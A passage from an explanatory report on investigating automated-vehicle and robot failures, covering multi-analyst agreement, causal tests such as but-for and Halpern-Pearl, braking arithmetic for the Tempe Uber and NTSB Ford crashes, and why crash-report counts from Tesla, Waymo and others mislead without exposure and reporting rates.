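In a third incident, a truck stopped unloading because its trailer was tilted. After a remote restart, it finished unloading with the trailer still tilted. The reporter suspected the choice of unloading spot. While looking for evidence against that theory, the seed evaluator found that restarting reset the tilt check, which then showed a safe angle for long enough to finish unloading. Three other analysts found the same fault without seeing the reporter's theory.

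These cases support testing a reporter's theory separately instead of trusting or discarding it. They all come from one company's trucks, though, and the ramp is the only clear example of the single agent being misled. The tickets, recordings and code are confidential, so outsiders can't check the results.

Outsiders would find it hard to match those results because they usually lack the source code, and the code analyst contributed to eight of the nine explanations that at least one engineer accepted. They could still borrow parts of the method, because a company's crash narrative often mixes observations with the company's theory, as a ticket does. A research team could give most of its members only the observations and ask one person to test the theory. Alliance Manchester Business School's *managing psychological blind spots* similarly recommends appointing a devil's advocate.

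### What agreement between analysts is worth

Agreement among analysts is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. If three analysts are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong in only 0.8% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong in 20% of cases, so the second and third opinions add no evidence.

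Most groups of analysts fall between these extremes. A common way to estimate how many independent opinions a group is worth is

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of analysts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For example, four analysts with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much independent evidence as 1.6 analysts.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations for language models that judged which of two responses was better. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only about 1.4, because their errors had a correlation of 0.56. These models were more accurate than the open ones, but they tended to make their mistakes on the same comparisons.

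Using different models can make it slightly less likely that they will all be wrong. In a test based on the card game Hanabi, *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that four different Claude models all misread a teammate in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of a single model.

Seegers and colleagues did not measure how often their analysts made the same mistakes. Different methods and separate sessions may have made the analysts more independent, but using the same model probably made them less so. Keeping the sessions separate was sensible. *POIROT* (2026) tested AI agents that voted on which of them had caused a failure. When the agents read each other's assessments first, unanimous votes became much more common. In one set of tests, most assessments mentioned a harmless oddity in the data, and many votes shifted to the wrong agent.

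Working in separate sessions can't correct a mistake in the evidence that all the analysts share. The scripts that build the event chain flag unusual values, so they can miss a fault in which a message was never sent. Every analyst then starts from a timeline without the crucial event, and they may all reach the same wrong conclusion.

People who study public records have the same problem. If ten researchers read the Tempe report and agree on how Uber's software classified the pedestrian, their agreement shows that the report is clear, but none of them has checked it against Uber's log.

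## Working out what would have prevented a failure without re-running it

Analysts who agree on everything the Tempe car did can still disagree about whether earlier braking would have saved the pedestrian. The fourth premise is that an analyst can settle such questions from the record.

High-school physics often gives a usable answer when the question is only about motion, but an answer that depends on how software would have reacted usually requires running the software.

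### The but-for test

The usual starting point is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang) applies the test to a delivery drone by replaying its flights in a simulator. An attacker raises one of the drone's control gains from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone flies normally for several days, then crashes when it makes a sharp turn in a strong gust. In the replay, removing either the gain change or the gust prevents the crash, but removing an unrelated settings change does not.

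So the gain and the gust are both but-for causes, and the other setting is not. The test doesn't rank the two causes, although an operator could have corrected the gain but not stopped the gust.

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when two causes would each have been enough to produce the failure. Suppose two programs each order a warehouse robot into an aisle where a worker is standing, and the robot enters and injures the worker. It would have done the same if only one program had given the order, so by the test neither order caused the injury.

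Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of cause that handles such cases, and *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses a modified version. The analyst may change several events at once and may hold other facts as they actually were. The cause is a set of events that, if changed together, would have changed the outcome, and no event can be left out of the set. Cancelling both orders would have kept the robot out of the aisle, but cancelling only one would not, so the two orders together are the cause.

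Holding facts fixed matters when one cause is a backup for another. Suppose the second program sends its order only if the first program doesn't. The first program sends its order, so the second never does. If the analyst removes the first order, the second program sends its own and the worker still gets hurt. If the analyst also holds fixed the fact that the second program sent nothing, the robot stays out, so the first order is the cause.

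### A backup cause in the Tempe crash

The Tempe software had a backup of this kind. Without the 1-second pause in braking, the rule against braking hard just to soften an impact would still have applied, because the car was already too close to stop within the software's limits when the pause began.

If the pause alone had been removed, the other rule would have prevented hard braking instead, so the pause fails the but-for test as a cause of the failure to brake. It does qualify as a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, because it actually prevented braking during that second. If we remove the pause while holding fixed the fact that the other rule had not yet come into play, the car brakes.

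The Halpern-Pearl answer explains what happened. The but-for answer is useful for planning a repair, because it shows that deleting the pause alone would have led only to an earlier alert and an earlier gentle slowdown. According to the NTSB, Uber changed both rules after the crash.

### Grading shared causes

Du and Chen built Audita, a system for investigating accidents among machines and AI programs that give each other commands. It grades each cause with a formula based on work by Halpern and Hana Chockler:

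ρ = 1 / (number of events changed + number of facts held fixed)

An ordinary but-for cause gets a grade of 1, because the analyst changes one event and holds nothing fixed. The two orders to the warehouse robot get ½ each. If five programs had each sent a sufficient order, each order would get ⅕. The grades need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of the blame. In the drone crash, the gain and the gust would each get 1.

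Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the accident. It grades the rest, then re-runs the episode without each supposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of the accident falls. Du and Chen tested it on more than 1,000 simulated incidents patterned on 42 public reports of robot accidents. Audita's grades were all correct. When two causes were each enough to produce the accident, a simpler method that removes one event at a time assigned no responsibility to either. Audita's perfect score shows that the method can be carried out, but it is less impressive because the researchers built the correct answers on the same theory of causation.

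One of their tests pairs incidents that have identical transcripts. In one incident, two commands both took physical effect, and in the other, a lockout stopped one of them. Every method that read only the transcript gave the same answer for both incidents, so it was wrong about one. If a public record omits whether a command took effect, no theory of causation can make up for the omission.

For its strongest results, Audita also needs more than most investigators have: software they can re-run exactly, with the same model and random seeds, and a log in which each program signed its messages at the time.

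### Braking earlier in Tempe

For the Tempe crash, we can work out without software how fast the car would have hit the pedestrian if it had started braking when it recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact.

At that moment the car was traveling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 meters a second, and was 22.3 meters from the point of impact. Under the software's limits on deceleration (7 m/s²) and on how quickly it could build (5 m/s³), full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. While deceleration builds at a steady rate j from zero, the speed and distance after t seconds are

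v = v<sub>0</sub> − ½jt²

d = v<sub>0</sub>t − ⅙jt³

With j = 5, the car covers the 22.3 meters in 1.23 seconds, before it reaches full braking. By then it has slowed by only 3.8 meters a second, so it hits her at 15.5 meters a second, or 35 mph.

After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20. The car then reaches full braking in 0.35 seconds, having covered 6.6 meters and slowed to 18.1 meters a second. For the remaining 15.7 meters it decelerates at a constant rate a, and the standard formula applies:

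v² = v<sub>1</sub>² − 2ad = 18.1² − 2 × 7 × 15.7

This gives 10.4 meters per second, or 23 mph. If full braking started instantly, the same formula applied to the whole 22.3 meters would give 7.8 meters per second, or about 17 mph.

These results assume that the pedestrian keeps walking along the same line at the same pace, the road has enough grip for the braking, and the operator does nothing. They also assume that the car was not yet slowing at 1.2 seconds, which is slightly wrong because it was already losing about 1 meter per second each second for a planned turn. The last column below accounts for that slowing.

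| How fast deceleration can build | Impact speed, starting from no braking (mph) | Impact speed, counting the slowing for the turn (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s³ (limit at the time) | 35 | 31 |
| 20 m/s³ (limit after the crash) | 23 | 22 |
| Instantly | 17 | 17 |

The actual impact speed of about 39 mph includes the slowing for the turn, so 31 mph is the fairer comparison in the first row. The limit on how quickly braking could build mattered more than the 7 meters per second squared cap, because the car never reached the cap in the first calculation.

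The car doesn't stop in time in any of these cases. The collision might still have been avoidable, because a slower car also arrives later. With instant braking, the car would have reached the impact point about 0.44 seconds later. The pedestrian, walking at 1.6 meters a second, would have been about 70 centimeters farther across. Whether that would have been enough for her to clear the car depends on which part of its front would otherwise have hit her.

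The same formulas can show the last moment when braking would have stopped the car before it reached her. The car needed about 41 meters to stop under the old limit, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. Under the new limit it needed about 32 meters and could have started as late as 1.7 seconds before impact. At both moments the software still classified her as a bicycle traveling along the next lane.

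### The NTSB's calculation for the Ford crash

The NTSB used similar arithmetic to ask whether a new US rule on automatic emergency braking would have helped in San Antonio, where the Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 74 mph. The rule, which takes effect for most new vehicles in September 2029, requires a car to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. From 62 to 90 mph, the brakes must come on, but the rule doesn't specify how much they must slow the car.

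The board assumed braking at 1 g (9.81 meters per second squared), with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. It found that a car at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet away to avoid a collision. A car at 74 mph that started braking at the same distance would hit at about 39 mph. The board cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

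To check the first figure, suppose that the car doesn't slow at all during the 0.2 seconds. At 62 mph, or 27.7 meters a second, it travels 5.5 meters in that time. Stopping then takes

27.7² / (2 × 9.81) = 39.1 meters

The total is 44.7 meters, or 147 feet, which is within a foot of the NTSB's figure. But the same assumption doesn't reproduce the board's second figure. At 74 mph, the car travels 6.6 of its 44.5 meters before the brakes take effect, and it hits at 42 mph instead of the board's 39.

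The other natural assumption is that braking builds steadily over the 0.2 seconds. That lowers the impact speed to 38 mph, but it also shortens the distance needed to stop from 62 mph.

| Assumption about the first 0.2 seconds | Distance to stop from 62 mph (feet) | Impact speed from 74 mph, braking from 146 feet (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| No slowing | 147 | 42 |
| Steady build-up | 138 | 38 |
| NTSB's published figures | 146 | 39 |

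Neither assumption reproduces both of the board's numbers, so the board may have used one for the distance and the other for the impact speed. A steady build-up from the Ford's recorded 74.7 mph, instead of a rounded 74, gives 39 mph. An analyst who uses either assumption consistently, with its matching stopping distance, gets 41 or 42 mph.

A fifth of a second matters this much because a steady build-up has the same effect as about 3 extra meters of full braking. Once the car has slowed to 40 mph, each extra meter reduces its speed by more than 1 mph.

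The difference doesn't undermine the board's point that braking from 146 feet would have made the crash far less severe, but it could change the answer in a closer case. If the Tempe car had been free of its software limits and able to brake at 1 g, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have stopped it 1.3 meters short of the pedestrian, assuming the braking built steadily. If the car didn't slow during the build-up, it would have hit her at about 8 mph. An error of a tenth of a second in the log would move the car by 2 meters, more than the 1.3-meter margin, so we can't determine by arithmetic whether the brakes alone could have saved her.

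### Where arithmetic stops

The most important number in the Ford calculation, 146 feet, is the distance at which a car that complies with the new rule would have to react at 62 mph. It didn't come from the crash, and a real system at 74 mph might react sooner, later or not at all.

The Philadelphia crash shows how much the result depends on when the car detects the obstacle. The Ford's system first registered the stopped Elantra about 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 49 feet away. That is about 100 feet later than in the earlier calculation. If the car had started braking at that point, it would have slowed from 71 mph to about 65 mph, using the same physics and assuming the NTSB's 1 g of deceleration and no slowing while the brakes build up.

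The equations don't predict when a system will detect an obstacle. An analyst can put in an earlier time, but that only assumes the improvement in question. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems combining radar and cameras to identify a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed. If that is right, braking earlier would have required a different system.

Some evidence about how a system would have reacted is available without running any code. The NTSB concluded from track tests of the same model, in which the warning and braking systems had performed well at lower speeds, that if the Philadelphia Ford had been traveling at the 45 mph limit, those systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. The board was right to say only "more likely", since a good result on a test track doesn't guarantee the same result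 at night in a work zone.

The behavior of other drivers can also help show whether a crash was avoidable. In San Antonio, a driver ahead of the Ford came upon the same stationary Honda at what she estimated was 65 to 70 mph and changed lanes in time. This supports the NTSB's view that an attentive Ford driver could have reacted. In Philadelphia, the driver of the Genesis also swerved around the stopped cars, but she lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road. Her case is good evidence that a driver could have avoided the stopped cars, but not that the driver would have avoided crashing altogether.

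### Uber's re-run

Someone has to run software to find out how it would have reacted. At the NTSB's request, Uber fed the sensor data recorded in the Tempe crash to a version of its software from September 2018, six months after the crash, to estimate what its changes would have done. That version no longer paused before braking, could brake hard to soften an unavoidable impact, and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

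According to Uber, the new software recognized the pedestrian, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 78 meters away and traveling at 44.8 mph, so it could have stopped with an average deceleration of 2.6 meters per second squared, well under half of the software's limit. If Uber's result is right, the new software would very probably have prevented the crash with ordinary braking.

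No one could have calculated the 4-second figure by hand. But the re-run doesn't show which change caused the improvement. The September version included changes Uber didn't describe, and Uber reported no runs that tested the changes one at a time. Keeping the object's history probably mattered more than removing the pause, because the new software reacted nearly 3 seconds before the old pause began. A better classifier could also explain much of the improvement.

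Once the new software brakes, the car is no longer where it was on the original drive, so the recorded sensor data no longer matches what its sensors would have picked up. The re-run is therefore good evidence of when braking would have begun, but working out what would have happened next takes a simulator or arithmetic like that above.

Only Uber could run the test, and by then its engineers knew which crash the software had to handle. An outsider can check that the reported times and distances are consistent, but cannot verify that the software would have behaved as Uber reported.

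### Comparing the software's plans with what happened

In *ACAV*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) try to get some of the benefit of a re-run from recordings alone. Their tool works on the messages between a driving program's modules, which record what the program detected, how it expected other road users to move, and what it planned to do. ACAV divides these messages into frames of 0.08 seconds and discards stretches unrelated to the accident.

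For each suspicious frame, it uses the later part of the recording to find where the other vehicles really went. It then works through a series of checks:

1. If the program had marked the other vehicle as one to ignore, the error was in setting priorities.
2. If the planned path was clear of the predicted positions but not of the real ones, the prediction was wrong.
3. If the prediction was right, the tool looks for a bad decision, such as overtaking at a junction, or an unsafe speed plan.
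4. If the plan was safe but the car didn't follow it, the car was out of control, for example because it skidded.

A reader can do a small version of this by hand with the Tempe table. The prediction at 2.5 seconds that the "bicycle" would stay in the left lane fails the second check.

ACAV found at least one such error in 103 of 110 accident recordings from Apollo, an open-source driving program made by Baidu. The researchers then added known faults to Apollo and collected another 1,206 recordings. ACAV was right in 96% of cases where the fault was in prediction and 86% where it was in planning. All these accidents happened in a simulator, although the analysis doesn't use one.

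An error that comes before a crash isn't necessarily a but-for cause of it, and ACAV never tests what would have happened without the error. The tool reported a car out of control in all 103 accidents because they all took place in rain or snow, but some of those skids may have made no difference to the outcome. In the Tempe crash, the software's prediction was wrong, but that doesn't establish whether a correct one would have led the old software to brake in time.

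### Changing one thing and running it again

In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) re-run an accident to test what would have prevented it. They rebuild it in a simulator with the driving software running, then search for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it. They compare the messages from the two runs to find which module first behaved differently. Finally, they restore the original surroundings and look for the smallest change to that module's settings that also prevents the accident.

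A driving program called LAV once stopped suddenly in a roundabout. When the researchers removed a red truck ahead, the program no longer stopped. The truck looked enough like a red light to raise the program's estimated need to brake to about 0.2, above its braking threshold of 0.1. Raising that threshold also prevented the stop, but raising the maximum speed did not.

The researchers tried ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents, which they sorted into 12 types. It found a responsible setting for 10 of the types. In one of the other two, vehicles hit the car from the side or behind, and in the other, the car had no workable route and ran into a curb or vegetation. The researchers attributed both to missing features, so there was no setting to correct. Narrowing the search to one module made it practical. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found nothing in 12 hours.

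A change that prevents one accident can still be a bad remedy. In another case, LAV stopped for a red light that was meant for a different road. The smallest change ROCAS found was to raise the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that setting, LAV would also drive through many red lights that did apply to it. Feng and colleagues checked their changes on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs and found that the cars completed more of their trips. But small variations on the same accidents are a weak test of what the car would do elsewhere, and the researchers describe ROCAS as a help in tuning settings, not in fixing them.

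### What re-execution costs

RVPlayer, the tool behind the drone example, has to account for wind, a problem that ROCAS mostly avoids. Ordinary drones don't measure the force of the wind directly, so RVPlayer uses a mathematical model of how the drone should move in still air. During the flight, it subtracts the motion the model predicts from the motion the sensors measure, and records the difference as the effect of the surroundings. In the replay, it applies the same disturbance to a simulated drone with a changed setting or line of code.

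Like MayDay, RVPlayer works only if someone installed its logger before the flight. The other methods have demands of their own.

| Method | What runs again | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation | Nothing | Speeds, times and distances |
| ACAV | Nothing | Messages between the software's modules |
| Uber's re-run | Later driving software | That software and the raw sensor data |
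| ROCAS | The driving software, in a simulator | The software and its settings, a map, and the positions of other road users |
| RVPlayer | The control program, with a simulated vehicle | The program, a model of the vehicle, and logs from a special recorder |

Public records of car crashes rarely meet any of these requirements except the first. Feng and colleagues used simulated accidents partly because companies treat data from real ones as proprietary. Outsiders have the best chance of doing this analysis with drones that run open-source autopilots, but the ordinary logs from these drones lack the disturbance data that RVPlayer needs.

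Besides requiring access, a replay depends on how accurately the simulator models the vehicle and the world. Choi and colleagues tested theirs against real flights, which is an unusually direct check. They flew a real drone around a square while changing three of its settings. The same day, they flew the route again with different combinations of the changes left out, five times for each combination. Then they replayed the first flight in the simulator, leaving out the same combinations of changes. The replayed paths stayed close to the real ones.

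However, the check took place in a light breeze. The researchers could not recreate the conditions of the crash in a strong gust, so they compared that replay with another simulation. Two simulators can agree because both contain the same mistake about how a drone behaves in turbulent air, and crashes often happen in conditions where nobody has been able to compare the model with a real flight.

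## Drawing conclusions from many reported failures

Even a perfect replay of a crash explains only that crash. To find out which failures are common, or whether one system is safer than another, an analyst has to compare many failures. This comparison depends on the fifth premise, that the recorded failures are representative of those that occur, and public collections of crash reports rarely satisfy it.

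### Why a count is not a rate

Federal reports list about 20 crashes of driverless cars in 2022 and more than 400 in 2024, based on yearly totals and percentages that Espeland compiled at NHTSA. Espeland links the rise to these cars driving more miles. To tell whether the cars became more dangerous, an analyst has to divide the crashes by exposure, such as miles driven. If a fleet has 20 crashes in 10 million miles one year and 40 crashes in 40 million miles the next, its crash rate has halved, from 2 per million miles to 1, even though it had twice as many crashes.

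The crashes and miles used to calculate a rate must also come from the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from an international database by autonomous miles driven in California and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. It warns that some of the incidents happened outside California, and that some were near misses or software oddities that no human driver would report to the police. These differences weaken the comparison with the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, even though the two figures look close.

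A count also gives every crash the same weight, however severe. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

### Why failures alone can't show what causes failure

Suppose that 60% of a robotaxi fleet's crashes happen at night. This might mean that its cameras work badly in the dark, or only that the fleet does most of its driving at night. To tell which, an analyst needs to know about the trips that went well:

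relative risk at night = (night crashes / day crashes) ÷ (night miles / day miles)

Suppose 60% of reported crashes happen at night. The relative risk of driving at night also depends on the share of miles driven at night, which the crash reports don't show. If that share is 60%, the relative risk is 1, meaning crashes are equally likely per mile by night and by day. If it is 30%, the relative risk is (60/40) ÷ (30/70) = 3.5.

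Front-to-rear collisions between vehicles make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% for human drivers. Yet Waymo's cars were in only 88 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 169 over the same distance. The share is larger because the other types of crash fell even more, so it isn't evidence that Waymo's cars have a special problem with this type. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types, describes the reverse case, in which a type whose rate falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of crashes.

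### How reporting changes the numbers

Because companies can report only the crashes they know about, the number of reports is

reported crashes = miles × true crashes per mile × chance that a crash is noticed and reported

The table applies this to two invented fleets that are equally safe. Fleet A's cars notify their maker when they crash, while Fleet B's maker relies on customer complaints.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
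|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 300 million | 100 million |
| True crashes per million miles | 2 | 2 |
| True crashes | 600 | 200 |
| Chance of a report | 90% | 10% |
| Reported crashes | 540 | 20 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Fleet A has 27 times as many reports as Fleet B. Dividing by miles driven corrects for the difference in exposure, but Fleet A still looks nine times as dangerous. Fleet B's cars could crash four times as often as Fleet A's and still look safer.

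If analysts don't know how likely a crash is to be reported, they can't calculate the true crash rate from reports and mileage. They can reduce the problem by comparing only crashes that are hard to miss, such as those that set off an air bag, or by estimating how many crashes go unreported.

### Who reports crashes of partial driving automation

The federal file on partial driving automation looks a lot like this example. NTSB reviewed the file for its 2026 report on the two Ford crashes and found that Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Two other carmakers had submitted 99 and 60, and the remaining 17 had submitted 31 or fewer each.

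Other carmakers sell many cars with similar features. A study of companies other than Tesla, whose cars make up 80% of the US passenger fleet, found that 54% of their 2023 models had automatic lane centering. The NTSB suspected that the main difference was how companies learn of crashes. Tesla's telematics was the source for 83% of its reports. Telematics is listed as the source for only 2 of Ford's 35 reports, and in one of those, according to the description, the driver told Ford. The board concluded that many crashes are probably missing from the file.

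The NTSB's percentages give a rough estimate of how much telematics raises Tesla's share of the reports. Without the reports that came from telematics, Tesla would have about 415 and all the other carmakers together about 320. Tesla's share would fall from 85% to a little over half, which is still a lot for one company. Its share without telematics might be higher than this, because Tesla would have heard about some of the excluded crashes from customers.

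NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), about an investigation of Autopilot, also concludes that telematics does not fully account for the difference. Tesla drivers may use the automation for more miles or crash more often per mile while using it. The file contains no mileage, so it can't be used to determine which.

Tesla's own reports are incomplete too. Its telematics mostly detects crashes that set off an air bag, a seat belt tensioner or a similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an air bag. A car also needs a phone signal and an undamaged antenna to send a crash report. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telematics had missed.

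NHTSA reviewed 956 Tesla crashes individually rather than ranking carmakers by their number of reports. It set aside 377 in which another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or there was too little evidence. For 109 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something, NHTSA had enough data to work out when an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of these, the driver could have seen it at least 5 seconds before impact. These drivers had satisfied the car's attention checks, which is good evidence that the checks were too weak. Tesla recalled the system in December 2023.

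The crashes are much weaker evidence of how often drivers stop paying attention. NHTSA found that in 82% of 135 incidents the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. But drivers who brake early usually avoid crashing, so late braking would be common among crashes of any car.

### What 1,493 reports on automated driving systems contain

Companies that run robotaxis are more likely to know about their crashes because they own the cars, which carry sensors. Espeland's team classified by type 1,493 reported crashes involving automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025. Of the 1,437 that involved light vehicles, 31% were rear-end collisions, 21% were sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, and 20% involved backing.

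Another vehicle struck the automated one in 94% of the sideswipes and 95% of the backing crashes. These figures record which vehicle hit the other, not who was at fault, so they don't show that human drivers caused nearly all of these crashes. In both of the sideswipe narratives that Espeland reproduces, a robotaxi's passenger opened a door just as another car was passing.

The presentation states that it makes no safety claims, and its figures couldn't support any without mileage or a comparison with human drivers. The figures are still useful as a catalog of what can go wrong. In 144 crashes, the car ran forward into something other than a moving vehicle, and 77% of these involved a stationary object such as debris, a chain or a gate arm. A developer can test for collisions with each of these objects without knowing how common they are.

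### Using a language model to assign causes

In *CRASH*, Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) used a language model to read the narratives, because reading thousands of them by hand takes a long time. They began with 7,892 records from the federal file and removed those with a missing or redacted narrative, which left 2,168. This step kept nearly all the reports on automated driving systems but only 352 of the 2,582 on partial driving automation. The results therefore provide little information about carmakers that redact their narratives.

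The model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that ran on the researchers' own computers, read one report at a time along with a set of rules and two worked examples. For instance, a parked or stationary car that someone rear-ends did not contribute to the crash unless it could have avoided it. For each report the model decided:

- whether the automated vehicle contributed;
- whether the main cause was the system, a person or the surroundings;
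- which part of the system failed, such as perception or planning;
- whether the system reacted late;
- whether there was a secondary cause.

It took about 30 seconds per report. It blamed the system for 69% of the crashes and attributed 64% to perception or planning.

Five researchers from the same group then checked CRASH's answers on 50 reports. It scored 86% on whether the vehicle contributed, 84% on late reactions, 76% on the main cause and 46% on which part failed. A keyword search scored 48% on whether the vehicle contributed, so the model was doing more than matching words.

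The 86% is still generous, because an answer counted as correct if at least one reviewer accepted it, and the reviewers agreed only 53% to 67% of the time. If every disagreement was between a reviewer who accepted the answer and one who didn't, a typical reviewer would have accepted as few as 63% of the answers. The sample was also only 50 cases, so even without the lenient scoring, a result of 86% would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 74% to 93%.

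The reviewers also had only the companies' narratives, so they couldn't check what had happened. In up to 68% of cases, they thought the report contained too little information to identify the part that failed. The finding that perception and planning failures dominate depends on identifying that part, which CRASH did correctly less than half the time. CRASH seems safer for sorting reports and finding ones worth reading than for measuring how often perception fails.

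The model's other main finding, that about half of the crashes were rear-end collisions, should also be read with caution. Silva and colleagues call this an unresolved challenge for automated driving, but Espeland's figure for automated driving systems is 31%. Even if every report on other kinds of vehicle in CRASH's data described a rear-end collision, including them would raise the share to only about 44%. The model may have counted some backing crashes as rear-end collisions. Waymo's figures also show that a type of crash can make up half of the total even if it happens less often than it does to human drivers.

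### The Autosteer claim

A mistake about exposure can reverse a conclusion. In January 2017, NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that it had opened after the fatal crash near Williston, Florida. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) states that Teslas' rate of crashes that set off an air bag fell by almost 40% after the company added Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. According to a footnote, the rate covered all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on.

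NHTSA did not publish the data, so Quality Control Systems, a small data analysis company, sued for them and received them in November 2018. NHTSA had counted 86 air bag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles, so NHTSA's division was correct.

To divide a car's miles into "before" and "after", NHTSA needed to know its mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla had supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after it, but for many cars one or both were missing. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (Quality Control Systems Corp., 2019) re-analyzes the data and groups the cars by how much was known about their mileage at installation.

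| Mileage at installation | Cars | Air bag crashes before | Air bag crashes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million miles | 64 in 52.8 million miles |
| Somewhere between two readings | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million miles | 45 in 63.2 million miles |
| Only a later reading | 14,260 | 15 in 0 miles | 46 in 78.4 million miles |
| No readings, so NHTSA assumed Autosteer was there from new | 14,791 | 3 in 0 miles | 32 in 41.5 million miles |
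| Other gaps | 135 | 0 in 0.1 million miles | 5 in almost no miles |

NHTSA counted 18 pre-Autosteer crashes in cars for which it counted no pre-Autosteer miles. This made the crash rate before Autosteer too high, so the improvement looked larger than it was.

The second row has a similar problem. Between the two readings, these cars drove about 59 million miles that NHTSA left out altogether. Depending on how many of those miles came before installation, the change in this group's crash rate could have been anywhere from a rise of about 60%, if all of them did, to a fall of about 77%, if none did.

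Exact mileage at installation was available for only 13% of the cars. In that group, the rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. The analysis by Quality Control Systems Corp. refuted NHTSA's claim, but it didn't show that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. With so few crashes, the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from about 4% to about 140%. The group also leaves out any car that a crash destroyed before it could receive Autosteer, which makes the rate before installation too low. Quality Control Systems Corp. declined to vouch for the data.

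Neither NHTSA nor Tesla defended the calculation. NHTSA had already called its comparison "cursory" in May 2018 and said it did not assess how effective Autosteer was. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the agency said it would review the new report with interest. Tesla replied that the data covered only about 1% of the miles its cars had by then driven on Autopilot, and that NHTSA had found no defect. The limited mileage is a fair reason not to apply the new result to later software, but it counts equally against the 40% figure, which Tesla had continued to cite.

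Even news about the correction confused counts with rates. Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report* stated that air bag deployments rose "from 0.76 million to 1.21 million", although there were 96 deployments in that group.

Quality Control Systems suggested a better design, which was to compare the cars with the same models that never had Autopilot. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made a similar comparison for Nissan and BMW cars in a 2024 study that the NTSB cites. Cars with partial driving automation did not have lower crash rates than the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. Tesla's figures remain in dispute, and a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey calls the analysis behind the company's current safety claims "weak and misleading".

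### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

Waymo's robotaxis now provide the best data for comparing an automated driving system with human drivers. The company publishes a list that links its crashes to the federal reports. It also publishes its driverless mileage, although no US rule required this while its cars were driving most of those miles. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

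| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

These figures include crashes that were other drivers' fault. The injury result has been stable. An earlier study found an 80% reduction after only 7.1 million miles. The serious-injury figure is less certain because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

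The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes an earlier version that covered 56.7 million miles. A fair comparison requires several adjustments.

The comparison between Waymo and human drivers counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes on both sides. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the crash rate would make the fleet look worse than it is, because the fleet's rate counts every one of its cars that crashes. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles.

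Some streets are more dangerous than others, so Waymo calculates its benchmark by weighting the human crash rate in each area by the share of its miles driven there. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If a robotaxi fleet does three quarters of its driving downtown, its benchmark is ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 2 = 5. A fleet that does three quarters of its driving in the suburbs would have a benchmark of 3. The real benchmarks for injury crashes range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

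**Under-reporting.** NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. To account for this, Waymo divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. This adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The other two rows aren't corrected for under-reporting.

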